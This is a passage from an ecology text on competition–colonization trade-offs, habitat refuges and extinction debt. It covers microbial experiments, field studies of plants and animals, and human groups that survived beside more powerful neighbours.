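The model also assumes that one cell of the stronger strain is enough to take over a well, but very small populations do not always behave that way. In *Fragmented micro-growth habitats present opportunities for alternative competitive outcomes*, Batsch, Guex and colleagues (2024) grew pairs of bacterial species both in droplets that began with a few cells of each and in cultures of about two million cells. Growing them in droplets could change which species won.

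### Making patches harder to reach

Livingston and colleagues tested habitat destruction indirectly, by cutting the dose of both strains by 70 or 90 percent instead of removing wells. In the patch equations, lowering colonization has the same effect as destroying habitat. After destroying 70 percent of the patches, each species holds the same share of the remaining patches as it would hold in an intact landscape if it colonized at 30 percent of its usual rate.

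They applied the cuts to two of the treatments in the table, with three plates for each level and three uncut controls, again for ten transfers. In the treatment with 5.2 cells of the stronger strain and 16 of the weaker per well, the weaker strain had been dying out. A 70 percent cut reduces these numbers to 1.6 and 4.9, and the model predicted that the stronger strain would then hold 62 percent of wells and the weaker one 29 percent. As predicted, the two strains coexisted better than before. A 90 percent cut leaves the stronger strain at 0.5 cells per well, too few to replace itself, and it died out. In the treatment with 2.0 and 51 cells, both strains had persisted, and the model predicted that isolation would eliminate the stronger one.

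Reducing access to patches first allowed the weaker competitor to persist and then eliminated the stronger one, as Nee and May's equations predict. The losses took several transfers, which Livingston and colleagues interpret as an extinction debt. At 0.5 cells per well, the number of wells occupied by the stronger strain roughly halves each day, and the model predicts that it takes about six transfers to fall from 48 wells to less than one.

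An experiment on living hosts suggests the same. *Experimental Immigration Mediates Ecological Selection and Drift in Monarch Microbiome Assembly* (2025) reported that when fewer microbes reached the guts of monarch caterpillars, the dominant family of bacteria, the Enterobacteriaceae, established less often and grew less. Other bacteria maintained higher numbers where it was absent. The evidence that they did better because the Enterobacteriaceae were missing is thin, since relatively few caterpillars received the lowest dose.

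The result should not be extended to landscapes where species coexist for other reasons. In *Extinction Debt in Source-Sink Metacommunities*, Mouquet, Matthiessen and colleagues (2011) simulated 20 species in 20 communities, where species did best in different places and migration kept them present elsewhere. When they destroyed four communities at random, some species vanished because they had lost the place where they were strongest. Others, the weaker competitors, vanished more slowly because the loss upset the balance between species across the region, while the best competitors sometimes gained. Experiments in wells filled with identical broth leave out these differences between places.

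### Protozoans and rotifers in linked bottles

Livingston and colleagues imposed the trade-off, so their experiment cannot show how often organisms have it. In *On Testing the Competition-Colonization Trade-Off in a Multispecies Assemblage*, Cadotte, Mai and colleagues (2006) had looked for it in 13 common laboratory species, eleven protozoans and two rotifers (microscopic animals that live in water).

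To rank colonizing ability, Cadotte and colleagues joined five bottles in a ring with thin tubes, put 25 to 60 individuals of one species in the first, and sampled all five every week for eight weeks. A species' score was its average time to occupy all five bottles over three runs. *Tetrahymena thermophila* needed one week and the rotifer *Philodina* more than five. The score reflects reproduction as well as travel, because a species has to multiply in a new bottle before it can be detected in a sample. They suspected that plant studies had often missed the trade-off because those studies measured only how well seeds disperse.

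To rank competitive ability, they grew every pair of species together, using three jars for each of the 78 pairs, and recorded which species were left after eight weeks. They ranked each species by how often it survived and by how many extinctions it caused, then averaged the two ranks to get its competitive rank. *Philodina* came first and *Tetrahymena* last.

The competition and colonization rankings were strongly opposed, with a correlation of −0.74, mostly because fast colonizers survived poorly. Colonizing rank had a correlation of −0.86 with how often a species survived but only −0.38 with how many rivals it eliminated, so slow colonizers were less consistently good at driving others out. The eviction model depends on both survival and elimination. Some pairs of species also didn't follow the trade-off. *P. aurelia*, the winner in Gause's earlier cultures, outranked *P. caudatum* in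 competition and also filled the ring faster, in two weeks rather than three.

Cadotte and colleagues' species came from suppliers, other laboratories and local ponds, and had lived in isolation for at least 1,000 generations. Their opposite rankings in competition and colonization therefore probably reflect how the organisms are built rather than recent adaptation to one another. Larger species competed better, perhaps because they store food better. But the species also eat somewhat different things, and the jars held only pairs of species, with no dispersal. The experiment shows that the trade-off exists in this collection, but not whether it allows any of the species to coexist.

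In an earlier, related experiment, Cadotte put such species in connected containers. Dispersal raised diversity in some treatments, but species with intermediate competitive and colonizing abilities gained most, and the fastest colonizers eventually lost out. Cadotte and his colleagues attributed this to the absence of disturbance, since nothing cleared containers for the fast species to refill.

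*Competition–Colonization Trade‐Offs and Disturbance Effects at Multiple Scales* (Cadotte 2007) examines disturbance in connection with the intermediate disturbance hypothesis, the idea that diversity is highest where disturbance is neither rare nor constant. The patch equations give a similar result. If the stronger species has a colonization rate of 0.2 and the weaker one 0.6, both persist only when the local extinction rate is between about 0.07 and 0.2. At lower rates, the stronger species leaves too few empty patches for the weaker one, and at higher rates it cannot replace itself. The scale of disturbance also matters, because the equations assume that patches empty independently. If one event clears the whole region, no neighboring patch is left to recolonize it, so the weaker species' faster colonization doesn't help.

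### Bacteria that do their own travelling

In *Ecological succession and the competition-colonization trade-off in microbial communities*, Wetherington, Nagy and colleagues (2022) let bacteria swim between habitats, whereas Livingston and colleagues had moved the cells themselves. Their chips had rows of 85 square chambers, each a tenth of a millimetre wide, joined by narrow corridors. *Escherichia coli* entered each row from one end and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* from the other, and a microscope recorded both for 48 hours in 72 rows.

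*E. coli* usually arrived first and settled the chambers thinly. *P. aeruginosa* followed as a dense front and took over most of them. Its average share of the occupied space reached about 80 percent after 12 hours, then fell to 65 percent. In shaken flasks, it always won within 36 hours, even when *E. coli* outnumbered it ten to one at the start. This is a more natural test than the plates because the species themselves differed in speed and strength.

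Fast colonizing alone does not fully explain the coexistence. *E. coli* also formed clumps in the corridors that blocked the advancing *P. aeruginosa*, which sometimes never got through. Because the blockages tend to break eventually, Wetherington and colleagues called the coexistence transient. The patch model also predicts that the weaker species would eventually be lost, since nothing in the chips emptied the chambers again, but 48 hours is too short to see this. The two species also coexisted, at about equal density, in strips without chambers or corridors, so the patches were not needed for short-term survival.

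Where competitors start can matter as much as how well they travel. Kuhn, Mamin and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial scales of competition and a growth–motility trade-off*, grew two strains of *Pseudomonas putida* on dishes for five days. The faster-growing strain ended up 5.4 times as abundant as the other when both started in a single droplet, but the two stayed about equally abundant when they started in separate droplets. On some dishes, the researchers added a fungus whose threads the bacteria can swim along. There, the slower-growing strain slightly outnumbered its rival among the cells that had spread (about 1.4 to 1) if the two had started apart. If they had started mixed, it vanished from the threads in two of four dishes.

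Even determining which of these strains travels faster has proved difficult. *Assessing the speed of individual bacteria dispersing on mycelial networks* tracked single cells of both strains on the threads of a fungus-like organism and found that one strain was faster among slow-moving cells and the other among fast-moving ones. The equations use a single number for a strain's colonization rate, and the average speed does not provide it here.

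*A fitness trade-off between local competition and dispersal in Vibrio cholerae biofilms* (2011) compared cholera bacteria that make a sticky coating with an otherwise nearly identical strain that cannot. On a surface, the coated cells won by a wide margin because the coating mainly helps their own descendants, but they were worse at leaving to settle elsewhere. This single trait was enough to create a trade-off between competing locally and spreading. *Impact of spatial distribution on the development of mutualism in microbes* reports that the strain without the coating had the advantage in liquid, where there is no surface to hold.

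*Competition-dispersal tradeoff ecologically differentiates recently speciated marine bacterioplankton populations* (Yawata, Menolascina and colleagues, 2014) describes two closely related populations of seawater bacteria that feed on drifting particles. One attaches to a particle and grows there. The other swims no faster, but it quickly detects new particles and moves to them. Because the particles soon disappear, this gives it a chance to compete. A mathematical model in *Particle foraging strategies promote microbial diversity in marine environments* suggests that short-lived particles are not enough for coexistence. In the model, strategies of staying and leaving coexisted only if cells also died on the particles, and otherwise a single strategy won.

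### When the stronger species leaves

A weaker competitor may also benefit from the stronger one's tendency to spread. Holt, Schultz and Nadell (2024), in *Dispersal of a dominant competitor can drive multispecies coexistence in biofilms*, grew *P. aeruginosa*, *E. coli* and *Enterococcus faecalis* together. In shaken liquid, *P. aeruginosa* displaced the others. In small chambers with flowing broth, where the cells form layers on the glass, all three persisted throughout the experiment, which ran for up to 25 days.

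*P. aeruginosa* grew dense, departed in large numbers, and grew back, and each departure made room for the other two species. To check that these departures allowed the species to coexist, Holt and colleagues deleted a gene that *P. aeruginosa* needs for them. The altered strain stayed in place and drove out *E. coli* entirely, but it colonized new places less well. In their simulations, each species could increase when rare as long as the departures removed mostly *P. aeruginosa*, but the three could not coexist if they all left in equal proportion.

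The researchers point out that this differs from the classic trade-off because the weaker species do not need to travel faster than their competitors. They survive in the same place, on ground that the stronger species gives up. Their survival therefore depends on a behavior of the stronger species that they cannot influence, and deleting a single gene eliminated that behavior.

### A stronger species that changes

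Livingston and colleagues kept both strains from evolving by thawing fresh bacteria from the same frozen stock before each transfer and using those as colonists. This was sensible for a test of the equations, which hold the rates constant, but it leaves out anything a stronger competitor might do to spread faster.

Experiments that allow bacteria to change suggest that they can move along the trade-off more easily than they can escape it. *No lone winners* (2026), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes bacteria at the surface of a liquid that kept switching between dispersing and staying put as they evolved, with no lasting winner. Ordinary cholera bacteria can make their coating or not as conditions change. *Environmental fluctuation governs selection for plasticity* reports that they left surfaces better than mutants that always or never made the coating, but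 that this advantage came with reduced competitive ability.

The weaker species is safe only as long as the stronger one's advantage in contests comes with a large enough disadvantage in colonization. In the plates where both strains persisted, the stronger one seeded 2.0 cells per well and the weaker one 51. If the stronger strain had doubled its seeding without losing any strength in contests, it would have held 98 percent of the wells, and the weaker strain would have needed 55 cells per well to survive, more than the 51 it seeded.

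## Field studies of plants, animals and shrinking refuges

Livingston and colleagues had to dilute their stronger strain to make it a poor colonizer. Field ecologists have to find out whether better competitors are naturally worse colonizers, and whether the difference is large enough for the weaker ones to persist.

### Annual plants and the size of their seeds

Annual plants seem the best group in which to look for a competition–colonization trade-off. Species in the same community put roughly the same resources into reproduction, so a plant can make many small seeds or a few large ones. Many seeds reach more open ground, while a large seed grows into a seedling that outcompetes its smaller neighbors. Seed mass commonly varies a hundredfold within one community. In *Coexistence and Relative Abundance in Annual Plant Assemblages*, Levine and Rees (2002) modeled whether this trade-off could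 let several species coexist, using measurements of how strongly seed mass affects seed number and competitive ability.

In the model, a plant of species i that grows without neighbors leaves λᵢ germinating seeds. Competition divides this number by 1 + Σ αᵢⱼNⱼ, where Nⱼ is the number of plants of species j and αᵢⱼ is the harm that each of them does to species i. Seed mass w determines both quantities:

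λᵢ = R/wᵢ and αᵢⱼ = (wⱼ/wᵢ)ˢ

R is the total resources that go into seeds, and s measures how much a larger seed helps in competition. Experiments on competing plants gave an s of about 0.62. Levine and Rees tried values of s from 0.5 to 1.5 and of R from 5 to 100.

If T is the total crowding, Σ wⱼˢNⱼ, then species i increases as long as T is below a limit of (R/wᵢ − 1)wᵢˢ. Only one species can win because all of them face the same T, and the one with the highest limit keeps growing after the others have started to decline, much as the species with the highest c/m does under pre-emption. With R = 5 and s = 1.5, seeds of 0.5, 1.67 and 4 milligrams give limits of 3.2, 4.3 and 2.0, so the middle species wins. With s = 0.62, the limits are 5.9, 2.7 and 0.6, so the smallest-seeded species wins.

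Levine and Rees ran a thousand simulations for each combination of values and never saw two species persist. Scattering the seeds over 10,000 patches did not change this, nor did keeping most of the large seeds in the patch where they fell. Two species could share the patches only if plants made very few seeds and s was about 4, more than six times the measured value.

The classic eviction model allows coexistence because its weaker species do not harm the stronger ones. In real annual communities, small-seeded plants are weaker competitors, but they are numerous enough to harm their larger-seeded neighbors. Levine and Rees nevertheless modeled the case in which larger-seeded species always win, and an average of 6.4 species coexisted. But the strongest competitor then had to be barely viable, with about 1.1 germinating seeds per plant, and the largest-seeded species tended to be the most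 common. In the Spanish pastures, British dunes and Arizona desert for which they had counts, large-seeded annuals are consistently rare. Hastings and colleagues proved that the eviction model can reproduce any set of abundances, but this does not resolve the mismatch, because their proof lets colonization rates vary freely and here seed mass fixes them.

Differences between places did produce coexistence. In one version, all species could live in half of the patches, and each smaller-seeded species could also live in some harsher patches that its stronger rivals could not tolerate. An average of 6.9 species persisted, and the small-seeded ones were the most common, as in nature. The trade-off affected how common each species was, but the species persisted because of the refuges. The refuges failed when plants made few seeds and large seeds gave little advantage, because the smallest-seeded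 species then won in the good patches too.

The competition data behind this are limited. They come from perennials that grew together for five weeks, and differences in seed mass explained only about a fifth of the variation in competitive effect. But Levine and Rees also cite a field experiment in which Lindsay Turnbull and colleagues sowed extra seeds into a limestone grassland until a shortage of seeds no longer held back any species. The small-seeded species still persisted, which counts against the idea that a colonizing advantage had kept them alive. The experiment is close to the test that Pacala and Rees had proposed.

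### Trees in a subtropical forest

Trees live too long for such experiments, so researchers estimate their competing and colonizing abilities from records of seeds and deaths. Bin, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Testing the competition-colonization trade-off and its correlations with functional trait variations*, did this for 13 species in a 20-hectare plot in southern China. They used ten years of seed-trap records to calculate how quickly each species would reach a vacant site. They measured competitive ability as a species' odds of surviving in the most crowded neighborhoods, where little light gets through. They compared the two abilities for trees with trunks 5, 10 and 20 centimetres across.

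At all three sizes, species that survived better tended to colonize more slowly, but the margins of error were wide enough to include no relation. Species whose seeds travel farther survived significantly worse, though only at the smallest size, and the number of seeds showed no clear relation to survival. With only thirteen species, the study could easily have missed a moderate trade-off.

Earlier studies disagree just as much. Among ten tree species in Puerto Rico, both seed number and long-distance dispersal traded off against competitive ability. Among 15 wind-dispersed herbs, dispersal alone traded off against competitive ability, but an index combining dispersal with seed number did not. Bin and colleagues think part of the conflict arises because studies measure different things as "competition" and "colonization". Even a clear trade-off would not establish that it lets weaker competitors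 persist in forests, because trees pre-empt space.

### What fertilizer does to a meadow

Long-term fertilization experiments tend to have the same three results in very different grasslands: the number of species falls, rare or previously absent plants replace the most common ones, and abundance becomes less even. Yamauchi, Ito and Shibasaki (2023), in *Competition model explains trends of long‐term fertilization in plant communities*, showed that the eviction model can produce all three.

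One model of fertilization ranks 80 species from the strongest competitor to the weakest, with each weaker species producing more offspring. It assumes that fertilizer raises every species' output, but helps strong competitors most because they start furthest below their maximum. In the model, the output of the 14th-ranked species almost quadruples, while that of the last-ranked species rises by only about 60 percent. Before fertilization, the 13 strongest competitors produce too few offspring to persist even without rivals. Afterwards, only the top two still produce too few, and the newly viable species displace many of the old ones.

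The change is slow. In the simulations, a local population lasted five time steps on average, but the community was still changing after tens of thousands of steps. The number of species rose for a while because new species appeared before the declining ones had died out. An experiment on peat fields found a similar temporary rise.

Yamauchi and colleagues chose the shape of the fertilizer effect themselves and compared only the direction of the trends with the experiments. Other explanations, such as stronger competition for light, also predict a loss of species. The study does show how general enrichment could hurt weak competitors indirectly, by letting stronger ones spread almost as fast as the weak ones.

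### Wasps that share their hosts

The eviction model also predicts that the two species should hold separate patches, since the stronger one takes over quickly wherever they meet. Two parasitoid wasps that attack the caterpillars of the butterfly *Melitaea cinxia* do not fit this prediction. (Parasitoids are insects whose young develop in or on other insects and kill them.) Lei and Hanski found the weaker competitor, which spreads better, in every butterfly population they sampled. The stronger one lived in only some of those populations, always alongside the weaker one.

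Amarasekare and Nisbet (2001), in *Spatial Heterogeneity, Source-Sink Dynamics, and the Local Coexistence of Competing Species*, suggested that the weaker wasp survives in the shared populations because more of its kind keep arriving from places its rival has not reached. They modeled two patches, one used by both species and one that only the weaker species can reach. Let φ be the harm the stronger species does to the weaker one, relative to the harm the weaker one does to itself. When the weaker species is rare, its growth rate is at its maximum in the refuge and 1 − φ times that maximum in the shared patch.

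If φ is 1.5, the species declines in the shared patch half as fast as it grows in the refuge. Its average growth rate over the two patches is positive, so it persists however much it moves. If φ is 3, it declines in the shared patch twice as fast as it grows in the refuge, and it survives only if its emigration rate is below (φ − 1)/(φ − 2) = 2 times its maximum growth rate. Above that, the refuge loses more individuals than it can replace, and the species disappears from both patches.

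In a third case, Harrison and colleagues studied the insects that feed on ragwort and found the strongest competitor in every patch. In Amarasekare and Nisbet's model, a weaker species cannot persist under those conditions by moving between occupied patches, however fast it moves. It needs some places where it is the better competitor, and it must not leave them faster than it can replace its losses there. The model accounts for the patterns seen in the field, but Amarasekare and Nisbet did not estimate its rates from the insects.

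### Three water fleas in hundreds of pools

The longest record of competing species in a patchy landscape comes from the Finnish coast. Since 1982, researchers have visited more than 500 rock pools on 17 small islands twice a year and recorded which of three *Daphnia* species live in each. The pools are almost ideal patches because they have clear edges, they dry out now and then, and the wind carries resting eggs between them.

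*Weak dispersal and landscape size inevitably promote local biodiversity in heterogeneous metacommunities* reports that a species alone in a pool in spring was still alone there in summer about 90 percent of the time, and interprets this as evidence of pre-emption. But the interval was only a few months and the pools were relatively isolated, so some of these species may have remained alone because no competitors arrived.

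Pairs of species lived together in fewer than 10 percent of pools that had fewer than ten neighbors, and more often where there were more pools nearby. In the study's theory, neighbors should help because they supply new arrivals to a species that would lose in an isolated pool. The species settles at a density where arrivals make up for losses, which is roughly the dispersal rate times its total density in the other pools, divided by the rate at which its rivals exclude it. If the dispersal rate is 0.001 and the exclusion rate 0.1, ten full pools elsewhere sustain it at a tenth of a full pool's density, and thirty sustain it at three tenths. The study used how often pools dried out as a proxy for the dispersal rate, and found that it made no detectable difference.

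The three species also prefer different pools, but over the years they occupy much the same ones. Dubart, David and colleagues confirmed in *Species coexistence and overlapping distributions in a metacommunity* that the conditions in a pool affect each species' risk of dying out differently, and that competitors raise this risk considerably. In their simulations, the species' distributions across the region still differed only slightly. Competition and partial refuges can therefore be invisible on a map of where species live, as in the two-habitat lottery.

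Luo, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Multispecies coexistence in fragmented landscapes*, fitted another model to 36 years of the same record and found a smaller role for competition, since including it improved the fit only slightly. They still found signs of a competition–colonization trade-off. *D. pulex* is the best at colonizing nearby pools, while *D. longispina* colonizes more slowly and makes *D. pulex* die out more often. *D. magna* has a different advantage, because its eggs travel much farther. The model predicts that all three species can coexist over the whole range of summer temperatures in the record.

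It also predicts that the order of extinction depends on how habitat is lost. Removing the smallest pools first would eliminate *D. pulex* once 65 percent were gone and hardly affect the other two species. If every pool shrank, *D. magna* would disappear at a 68 percent reduction and *D. longispina* at 85 percent. Removing pools at random would eliminate all three species somewhere between 60 and 70 percent. The rule that the strongest competitor disappears first does not hold here, as one would expect of species that differ in several ways at once. These are projections, and nobody has tested them by removing pools.

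### Looking for the spatial storage effect

If differences between places matter so much for coexistence, the spatial storage effect should be measurable. Measuring it requires knowing how well plants do without neighbors at many sites, and how much worse they do with neighbors at each site, for both a common species and a rare one. Removing neighbors at so many sites is laborious, which helps explain why Barabás and colleagues found so few measurements. In 2007, Anna Sears and Peter Chesson published a method for measuring the effect and illustrated it with desert annuals.

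Li and Chesson (2014), in *Multi-scale coexistence under spatially variable environments*, studied winter annuals in the desert at several scales, from a plant's immediate neighborhood to the whole landscape. They varied plant density and the competition faced by a few chosen species, and recorded how those species fared. Over two years, the effect was sometimes absent at small scales but present at larger ones, where the plants' surroundings differed more. The pattern also changed from one year to the next. They gave no figure for the effect's strength, so we cannot tell from their results whether it would outweigh, for instance, a 10 percent disadvantage in seed output.

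Most other evidence is indirect. *Plectritis congesta*, a wildflower of oak savannas, excludes its introduced relative *Valerianella locusta* when they grow side by side, yet both live in the same meadows. *A native annual forb locally excludes a closely related introduced species* showed that the native plant's advantage narrowed under dry conditions and that the native made fewer seeds on shallow soil. The researchers suggest that *V. locusta* may persist in the driest and shallowest spots and spread from there, but they did not measure whether it can increase there when rare.

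According to the same study, models based on close-range competition predict lasting coexistence for only a minority of the species that live together in grasslands in California, Spain and Australia. Storage effects may account for the rest, but the pattern would look the same if some of these species were slowly dying out.

### Native plants on poor soil

California's grasslands are a reason to take this possibility seriously. Annual grasses and herbs from the Mediterranean now dominate nearly all of the grasslands' original 9.2 million hectares. Seabloom and colleagues describe how many native species have vanished from fertile ground and survive on small hummocks of infertile soil formed from serpentine rock. The Mediterranean plants generally cannot invade these hummocks, so a botanist visiting one could conclude that its native plants were safe.

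Gilbert and Levine (2013), in *Plant invasions and extinction debts*, asked whether the hummocks can sustain their plants permanently. Using field measurements and a theory of how populations persist across a network of patches, they found that the invasion has made long-term survival much less likely. The invasion has shrunk the refuges, so the populations inside make fewer seeds and die out more often. It has also made the ground between refuges harder to cross. Before the invasion, a seed that landed between two hummocks could grow into a plant whose seeds could reach the next hummock, but the grasses now mostly prevent this.

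In an earlier report on this work, Gilbert and Levine (2010), in *Transforming Landscapes*, estimated that the loss of these plants between refuges had cut colonization by up to 90 percent for some species. Much of the dispersal between refuges depended on them, even though they could not sustain themselves and would seem expendable if only good habitat were counted. The best habitat, which yields up to three times as many seeds as the worst, is also the most heavily invaded.

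The one-species patch equation shows how slowly a loss like this takes effect. Suppose a native plant has a colonization rate of 0.2 a year and its local populations last 50 years on average, so that it occupies 90 percent of the refuges. An invasion then cuts its colonization rate to 0.02 and, by making the refuges smaller, shortens the average life of a local population to 33 years. The species is now certain to disappear, but it still occupies about 32 percent of the refuges after 50 years, 15 percent after a century and 5 percent after two centuries, and it takes about 350 years to fall to 1 percent. These rates are invented, but Gilbert and Levine also estimate that species doomed by the invasion will take hundreds of years to go extinct.

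Some ecologists doubt that introduced plants are a serious threat, since competition from them has driven very few native plants extinct. Downey and Richardson (2016), in *Alien plant invasions and native plant extinctions*, accept that no known extinction is entirely or directly due to introduced plants. But they object to using extinction as the only measure, because it is the last of six steps, the first of which is a population's deaths outnumbering its births. The later steps can also be very slow. Some seeds may survive in the soil for over 400 years, so a species can outlive its last visible plant by centuries. Where the vine *Clematis vitalba* had spread in New Zealand, surveyors could not find 24 percent of the native plant species again after 26 years. The missing species included 37 percent of the herbs but no tall trees.

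These disappearances are local and need not lead to global extinction. The evidence for an extinction debt is inconclusive because it comes from models whose rates were measured over a few years. The lack of extinctions so far is even weaker evidence against one, because the record is too short to show extinctions that take centuries. At this stage, a refuge where a species will eventually die out would look much the same as a safe one.

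Poor soil does not always protect native plants either. In a Hawaiian dry forest, researchers removed introduced species and planted native ones under different conditions. *Invasion and native species loss through local extinction* reports that invaders spread fastest in the favorable places where most native species lived, but caused significant native losses only where resources were scarce. Infertile soil keeps invaders out in California, but the invading grass in Hawaii can grow in such places, where native plants have fewer resources to spare.

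### A shore where the refuge held, and islands where it did not

Barnacles provide the textbook case of a secure refuge. In work published in 1961, the ecologist Joseph Connell studied two species on the Scottish coast, *Chthamalus*, which lives high on the shore, and *Balanus*, which lives below it. Young *Chthamalus* also settle lower down, but there *Balanus* grows over them, pries them off the rock or crushes them. When Connell kept *Balanus* away, *Chthamalus* survived well below its usual zone, which showed that competition had kept it out. *Chthamalus* keeps the upper shore because *Balanus* dries out and dies there during the long hours out of water.

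This refuge lasts because *Balanus*, the stronger competitor, tolerates drying less well than *Chthamalus*. Each new generation of *Balanus* larvae can reach the upper shore but fails there, because the falling tide exposes them to drying twice a day. *Chthamalus* therefore does not need to colonize new sites faster than *Balanus*. It remains safe as long as this difference in tolerance persists and the upper shore stays dry enough to exclude *Balanus*.

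Steller's sea cow, a giant kelp-eating relative of the manatee, once lived along much of the North Pacific rim. By the eighteenth century, the only population that Europeans found was around the uninhabited Commander Islands, off Kamchatka. The islands were a refuge only because hunters had not yet reached them. The naturalist Georg Steller described the species in 1741, when his ship was wrecked there. Fur hunters followed, killed the animals for meat, and had apparently wiped them out by 1768. People did not compete with sea cows for kelp, so this was not competitive exclusion.

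Mammoths on Wrangel Island, north of Siberia, illustrate the danger of small numbers. Rising seas cut the island off about 10,000 years ago, and its mammoths survived until about 4,000 years ago, long after most others had died out. Genetic evidence indicates that the population began with very few breeding animals, recovered to a few hundred, and stayed fairly stable until it vanished rather suddenly. The oldest known traces of people on the island are a few centuries younger than the last mammoths, and no evidence points to a competitor. The most likely cause is a disease, a run of bad winters or some other accident, though nobody has identified it. Mammoths on St. Paul Island in the Bering Sea also died out with no people present, about 5,600 years ago, as the lakes that supplied their fresh water shrank.

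### How long refuges last

Nobody has counted what share of refuges are permanent, and any such count would miss many that failed long ago. The cases above suggest that refuges last when the stronger species physically cannot live in them and when they are large enough, or well enough connected, for populations to recover from local losses. Where only distance keeps a rival out, or where populations depend on colonists that must cross occupied ground, survival today is weak evidence of survival over the next few centuries.

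Many habitat remnants carry an extinction debt. Published estimates range from 9 to 90 percent of the species now present, for debts that have already lasted 5 to 570 years. These estimates cover habitat loss in general, not only competition, and researchers are more likely to look for a debt where they already suspect one, so the estimates don't give the odds for a typical refuge.

How long an extinction debt lasts depends partly on how long the organisms live. *Habitat fragmentation causes immediate and time-delayed biodiversity loss at different trophic levels* found that, across 147 remnants of European grassland, the number of long-lived specialist plant species in a remnant matched the past landscape better than the present one, which is a sign of an extinction debt. Short-lived specialist butterflies showed no such lag after about 40 years, which may be many generations for a butterfly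 but only one for a perennial plant, so any butterfly extinctions caused by habitat loss were probably over.

Halley, Monokrousos and colleagues (2016), in *Dynamics of extinction debt across five taxonomic groups*, pooled data on past extinctions and calculated how long half of the doomed species take to disappear. For mammals, birds, reptiles and plants, this time grew roughly with the square root of the average number of individuals per species before the habitat was lost. If a landscape held a hundred times as many individuals per species, its remnant would therefore take about ten times as long to lose half of its doomed species.

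## Human groups that outlasted more powerful neighbors

Ecologists can seldom tell a lasting refuge from one whose inhabitants are slowly dying out, because the difference may take centuries to appear. Records of some human refuges cover centuries. Groups with fewer people, poorer weapons or less productive farming have lived for generations beside much more powerful societies, and archaeologists, historians and sometimes the people themselves have tried to explain how. "Weaker" here refers only to this difference in power.

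### Foragers in the Rhine–Meuse wetlands

Farming spread across Europe with people whose ancestors came from western Anatolia. Between about 6500 and 4000 BCE they mixed with local hunter-gatherers, and in most places their ancestry replaced 70 to 100 percent of the local ancestry. Around 5500 BCE the farmers settled the fertile loess, a soil of wind-blown silt, in the southern Netherlands and neighboring regions. North of the loess, the Rhine, Meuse and Scheldt ran through peat bogs, dunes and marshes, where people continued to hunt, fish and gather.

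In *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion*, Olalde, Altena and colleagues (2026) analyzed the DNA of 112 people who lived in and around the Rhine-Meuse wetlands between 8500 and 1700 BCE. About half of the local ancestry still came from hunter-gatherers some three thousand years after such high shares had disappeared from most of Europe.

The wetland people had contact with the farmers. All 43 men tested from roughly the first two millennia of farming in the region carried Y chromosomes, which pass from father to son, of types already present among the earlier hunter-gatherers. But 50 of 71 maternal lineages came from farmers. Women from farming communities had evidently joined the foragers, and they probably brought knowledge of farming. DNA cannot show whether they married in by agreement or came as captives. The wetland communities also grew some crops,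 so the way of life that lasted combined foraging and farming.

Olalde and colleagues suggest that the wetlands did not suit the early farmers' methods. Their evidence, that the unusual ancestry follows the waterways, fits this explanation but does not test it.

A second migration also had little effect at first. From about 3000 BCE, people with ancestry from the eastern steppe spread across much of Europe with a style of pottery called Corded Ware. Wetland settlements adopted the pottery, but in a small sample of three people from them, one had no steppe ancestry and the other two got only 12 to 16 percent of their ancestry from Corded Ware groups.

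The continuity ended after 2500 BCE, when people who used Bell Beaker pottery and descended mostly from Corded Ware groups appeared in the wetlands. Only 13 to 18 percent of their ancestry was local. Nobody knows what set off this migration, and the change could have been gradual, since several centuries may separate the two sets of skeletons. The newcomers farmed and hunted in the same river valleys and dunes as their predecessors. Olalde and colleagues infer that they either came from a similar landscape or learned from the locals how to live in this one. Either way, the wetlands were no longer difficult enough to keep outsiders away.

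### Do foragers keep only poor land?

Anthropologists have long suspected that foragers survive mainly on land that farmers do not want. If so, the foragers anthropologists have studied are a biased sample of those who once lived everywhere, a worry Marlowe (2005) noted in *Hunter-gatherers and human evolution*.

He and Claire Porter tested the idea in 2007 by measuring how much carbon plants take in per square metre each year, minus what they use themselves. The average was 600 grams on the land of 36 forager societies and 737 on the land of 150 farming and herding societies, but the figures varied by more than 400 grams within each group, and the difference was not statistically significant. Cunningham, Worthington and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Do modern hunter-gatherers live in marginal habitats?*, using more years of satellite data and areas drawn to match how far people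 travel for food. They found that herders had the poorest land, and they found no evidence that foragers had less productive land than gardeners or intensive farmers.

Medupe, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Why did foraging, horticulture and pastoralism persist after the Neolithic transition?*, used a larger sample and found, unlike the earlier studies, that foragers lived on less productive land. They counted a society as foraging if it depended on agriculture for less than 16 percent of its living, while the earlier studies had set the limit at 10 percent. The answer depends partly on where researchers draw the line between foraging and farming. Medupe and colleagues also doubt that plant growth is the right measure. Most of what grows in a rainforest, for example, is leaves and wood that people cannot eat.

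More usefully, they found that intensive farming was very rare in the wettest regions, where the only four societies that practiced it farmed at high altitude. In Africa it was less common where conditions suited tsetse flies, which spread a disease that kills cattle. Many African regions where people recently foraged or gardened now have intensive farming, because people can use engines to drill boreholes for irrigation, chemicals to clear out the flies, and electric fences to keep elephants off the crops. Whether land counts as poor therefore depends on the tools people have.

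Cunningham and colleagues also point to a gap in the data that remains under any definition. The floodplains of the Nile, Ganges, Yangtze and Mississippi are barely represented because modern societies have long occupied them. Any foragers who once lived there were gone before an ethnographer could record them, and displacement should have been most thorough in these places.

Some foragers have also had a choice. Codding and Kramer, in *Why Forage?*, argue from case studies that present-day foragers continue because foraging brings good returns compared with other available work, and because they would lose the social ties they build by sharing food if they gave it up. Such a group may persist beside farmers without being confined to poor land.

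### Hills beyond the reach of states

In *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009), the political scientist James C. Scott described a refuge from governments in the uplands that run from the central highlands of Vietnam to northeastern India and cover about 2.5 million square kilometers. He called the area Zomia, a name the historian Willem van Schendel had coined from words meaning "remote people" in languages of the region. According to Delalande's summary in *Zomia, Land Without State* (2013), Scott held that its mountains sheltered people for two thousand years.

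According to Scott, valley kingdoms lived on irrigated rice, which officials could easily find and tax because it stays in one place and ripens at a predictable time. These kingdoms had plenty of land but few people, and they conscripted, taxed and enslaved whomever they could reach. Some of those people fled uphill. Armies and tax collectors could follow only with great difficulty, because the people and oxen hauling grain up steep tracks soon ate it. In Scott's view, much of hill life then developed as a way to stay out of reach. People moved their fields often, grew root crops that they could leave hidden in the ground, and kept their kinship groups and leadership loose so that nobody could surrender to a conqueror on behalf of the rest.

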